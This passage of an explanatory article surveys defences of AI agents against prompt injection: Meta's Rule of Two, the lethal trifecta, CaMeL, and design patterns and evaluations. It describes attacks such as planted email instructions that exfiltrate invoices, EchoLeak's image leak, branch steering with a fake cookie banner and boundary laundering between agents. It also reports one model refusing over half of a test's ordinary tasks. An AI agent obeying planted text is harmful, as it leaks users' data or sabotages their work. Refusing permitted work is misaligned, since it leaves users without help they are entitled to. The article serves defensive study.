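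Suppose planted text persuades the office manager's assistant to add her latest invoice total to a web address. The resulting address has probably never appeared on the public web, so it fails the check no matter how thoroughly the attacker has convinced the model.

Some harmless addresses also fail the check. Certain websites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so OpenAI asks users to confirm every link to those sites, which adds to the approval prompts that people learn to click through. The check also guards only against data being sent out in an address. OpenAI points out that a page can pass and still be untrustworthy.

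### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

To steal data, an attacker also needs the agent to have access to it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. He was writing mainly for users. When researchers find this vulnerability in a company's product, the company usually fixes it quickly by blocking the route by which data could leave. But nobody does this for a user who connects one company's mail tool to another company's web tool.

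Four months later, Meta turned the warning into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does.

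Meta's Rule of Two differs from the trifecta mainly in its third property, which includes changing things as well as sending data out. The Rule of Two therefore covers sabotage as well as the theft that the trifecta describes.

| What the office manager's agent can do | Lethal trifecta? | May it act alone under the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise her mail, without sending or changing anything | No | Yes |
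| Read her mail and delete her files, but not contact outsiders | No | No |
| Read her mail and answer it | Yes | No |
| Read public web pages and send messages, with no private data | No | Yes |

Both rules still allow some harm. The agent in the last row could still send spam for an attacker, and the agent in the first row could give the office manager a false summary. Meta lists spam and misinformation among the problems its rule doesn't solve.

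Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which could satisfy it in several ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, but that would be of little use in an office that gets enquiries from new customers. It could work without any private data, which is hardly possible in a mailbox. Or it could have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient, which would suit most offices.

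An agent's properties can also change during a session. For instance, an agent might search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Planted text from the web would still be in its context window but could no longer make the agent send anything out.

The properties are easy to miscount. Microsoft 365 Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a designer might have counted only two, until the EchoLeak exploit got data out through an image. Willison considers the ways to leak data from an agent almost limitless, and they include a link that the user clicks.

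### How CaMeL works

Both rules apply to a whole agent, so a single untrusted email can restrict everything the agent does. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restricts individual pieces of data instead. It revives Hardy's idea of attaching authority to things.

It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, which uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never sees outside content. The quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels. The privileged model can then tell the software to show "summary 1" to the user without reading the summary.

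Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in this arrangement, and Willison (2025) acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user might ask the agent to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

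CaMeL adds a program called an interpreter to catch this. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, and the interpreter runs it line by line. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags. Before each use of a tool, a rule written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the action.

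When the office manager asks for her morning summary, the privileged model writes a program that fetches today's messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and displays the result. One message contains an instruction for AI systems to send the latest invoice to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads that message, and it can't send mail. The program has no line that sends anything, and the message can't add one.

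Later the office manager asks the assistant to send the invoice to the new address in her accountant's last email. If an attacker forged that email, the quarantined model will extract the attacker's address. But the address is tagged as coming from an email, and the company's rule allows invoices to go only to known contacts. The interpreter stops before sending and can ask the office manager to approve the address. She might still approve it by mistake, but she has one unfamiliar address to consider instead of a hundred routine prompts.

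The morning summary can still end by recommending tulips or report that a supplier has new bank details, because CaMeL controls where text goes and doesn't check whether it is true. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) raises this problem and suggests that another model check each answer before the user sees it. That would bring back a classifier and its weaknesses. The paper also points out that CaMeL trusts the user's own request, so it offers no protection if someone tricks her into pasting a planted instruction into that request.

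### What CaMeL costs

On the AgentDojo test, CaMeL stopped every attack but also kept the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared defences for an agent using GPT-4o. Without a defence, the agent completed 83.0% of its ordinary tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 53.6% of the tasks. The team couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones, so the figures with and without CaMeL come from different experiments. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced task completion from 63.5% to 30.0% and attack success from 30.7% to zero.

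CaMeL also uses more computing. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Most of the lost tasks fail because the privileged model has to write its program before it has seen any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, find that it needs a second one and fetch it. CaMeL's program can do this only if the privileged model planned for it. The program may also continue with the wrong data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports cases where a tool had no records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates, which the program used without detecting the mismatch.

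CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A stronger planner can presumably anticipate more of what might happen.

Somebody also has to write and update the rules. This worries Willison because, after two decades of working on application security, he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

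A much simpler defence appears to beat CaMeL on the same test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a language model clean each tool result before the agent read it. No attack succeeded, and the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks. But the cleaning model reads the attacker's text and could be fooled by a new attack, whereas CaMeL's planner never reads that text. AgentDojo can't measure this difference because its attacks are fixed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the test is too easy and recommend testing with attacks that adapt to the defence.

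### CaMeL on a computer screen

CaMeL seems incompatible with agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent normally checks the screen after every click to decide what to do next, but CaMeL does not let its planner see the screen.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got round this by having the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it could foresee. For example, the program closes a cookie banner if one is in the way and otherwise continues. The quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo.

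The team reports that the method keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, and it allows the protected agent five attempts at each. The agent completed only 28% on the first attempt. A small open model reportedly improved from 24.4% of all tasks on its own to 29.0% with CaMeL, but the second figure allows three attempts. With one attempt, it would have been about 22%. The experiment does show that an agent can do a fair amount of work on a screen its planner never sees, though it uses 1.88 times the usual number of tokens.

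An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and they demonstrated it with an advertisement that imitated a cookie banner. The program already contained a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, but each check failed against at least one attack.

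CaMeL's rules are also less useful when a system works by clicking on a screen. A rule can check the recipient of an email, but the position of a click isn't enough to determine whether it will close a banner or delete a file, because that depends on what is there at that moment.

### Several agents and other successors

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of agents that work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a coworker. A coordinating agent got the applications from a database agent, had them summarised and passed the summary to a third agent with a request to send it. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary. The coordinator's planner never saw it, but the third agent treated the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, so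 its planner read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has the gap if one of its tools can return untrusted text. Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that keeps tool output out of the instructions. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the remedy, even though the researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about data. On the maintenance tasks, the remedy lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points.

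The proof that the remedy works assumes a perfect interpreter, but the existing one has a known flaw. It sometimes fails to mark a result as untrusted when an untrusted value only determines which of two trusted values the program uses.

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a task can fail halfway, after the agent has sent some of the emails. *CaMeLoT*, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it starts. It maps every possible sequence of steps and searches the map for one that breaks a rule, such as an office might set against making a payment before a call-back. If it finds one, the planner receives that sequence as feedback and rewrites the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

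Other designs let the planner work step by step. Fides, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels each tool result and hides it from the planner only if showing it would make the planner's context less trustworthy or more confidential. This lets the planner see more information, but the planner has to run again at every step. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer screens, Fides did about as well as CaMeL over five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

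Two further designs accept a few successful attacks to complete more tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system, reduced attack success on one agent from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. *SecureClaw* (2026) completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL, which again stopped every attack. That comparison comes from the SecureClaw paper itself and used an adapted version of CaMeL, so it may not show CaMeL at its best.

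### Design patterns and sandboxes

A company may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
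|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside content | Change what the actions contain, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
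| Dual model | The planning model sees no outside content, and the reading model has no tools | Change a value that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect what the model does before the deletion |

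The map-reduce pattern would suit an office manager who wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and the software collects the files marked yes. A planted instruction in one file can at most get that file included, which the attacker could also do by sending a real invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend running every agent in a sandbox where possible. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which a program can reach only certain files and servers. Meta suggests that a web research agent use a sandbox with a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. OpenAI runs the small applications that ChatGPT can create in sandboxes, which prompt the user for consent when an application tries to communicate unexpectedly.

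A sandbox doesn't help when the attacker misuses something the agent is allowed to do. Tallam and Miller point out that if the agent may send mail, the sandbox will let it send a confidential file to a stranger. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that passwords and access keys may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorised to take there. The company deploying the agent therefore also needs narrower permissions inside the system, such as a list of permitted recipients or a maximum payment.

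### Faulty tests of the controls

Some of the evidence for such controls comes from unreliable tests. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, examined one test of tool-using agents and found four faults, each of which could produce a believable but wrong result. The software never delivered 39 of the 43 planted texts to the agent, but counted them as attacks. It also attributed task failures to defences when they had other causes, such as a missing file, and it kept no records of individual runs, which would have exposed these mistakes.

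The remaining fault, which had the largest measured effect, was that the test counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. For example, an office manager might ask her AI assistant to email her accountant while an attacker tries to have an invoice emailed to himself. The assistant would count as hijacked even if it ignored the attacker and emailed the accountant.

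When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. In a corrected version of the test, the rate for a small Llama model fell from 62.8% to zero, although the model had read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases. An inflated rate also makes defences look more effective than they are. A company that added a useless control and switched to correct scoring at the same time would think the control had stopped nearly all attacks.

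Shaw then tried several controls, one of which gave the agent only the tools that the user's request seemed to need. One of 43 attacks had worked against GPT-5.6 Terra, and this control stopped it. A language model that reviewed each action did not stop that attack and blocked more legitimate work. With the Llama model, restricting the tools increased failures on ordinary tasks from one in twelve to two in twelve. Shaw acknowledges that these numbers are much too small to rank the controls. None of the attacks adapted to the defence.

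AgentDojo has become less informative for a different reason, because the strongest models now resist its attacks unaided. In the version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for groups of agents, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 and only 1.5% of those on Claude Fable 5 succeeded when the models ran without CaMeL. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. The test can therefore show little about how much CaMeL protects these models or how much it hinders their ordinary work.

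### Broad access and permissions for each task

People want a general-purpose agent because it can handle whatever comes up, and every limit described here reduces that ability. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this objection. They think general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and their patterns deliberately prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Meta concedes that it will be hard to fit some popular uses into its rule, such as an agent working in the background with nobody to ask.

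An agent can handle many tasks without holding every permission during each one. With CaMeL, the program for the office manager's summary has no step that sends anything, but the program for her next request may have one, and she doesn't have to change any settings.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits on what agents may do with the authority they receive. The limits reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. To test the limits without relying on the model's own resistance, the researchers inserted the attacker's action directly, as if he had taken over the model completely, and observed no theft of data. They also list 14 cases in which the attack used the same type of action as the user's task, so a limit on types of action couldn't separate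 the two. For example, an assistant that has permission to pay one supplier's invoice could still pay it into the wrong account unless another rule checks the account number.

Setting permissions for each task works badly when the task depends on outside text. If the office manager tells her assistant to do whatever today's messages require, nobody can list the necessary permissions before reading the messages. She could ask for a summary first and then request each action separately. That takes longer, and a false summary might still mislead her, but she would decide on each payment or reply herself.

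For office work, the argument for setting permissions by task seems stronger than the objection, because people can usually say in advance what they want done, and the drawback appears to shrink as planners improve. A coding agent that works alone for a day is a harder case because most of its steps depend on what it finds along the way, including text that strangers wrote.

### What personal agents restrict in late 2026

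The companies behind widely used agents have mostly kept their agents' broad access and added checks on individual actions. OpenAI's March account of ChatGPT's defences describes safety training, Safe Url, sandboxes and requests for confirmation, but no planner isolated from outside text. In July 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Work, which Willison calls "extraordinarily confusing" and very powerful, and he files his guide to it under "lethal trifecta". Anthropic's Claude Code relies by default on the classifier in its auto mode.

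Meta's rule would let such an agent combine all three properties if the check on its actions is reliable, but people disagree about what counts as reliable. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Willison argues that even a 99% detection rate is inadequate for security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

Users who connect their own tools therefore have to set the strictest limits themselves, and Willison advises them to leave out one part of the trifecta. The office manager could do this by turning off automatic replies and blocking links and pictures in her assistant's answers, though she would then have to send her own mail.
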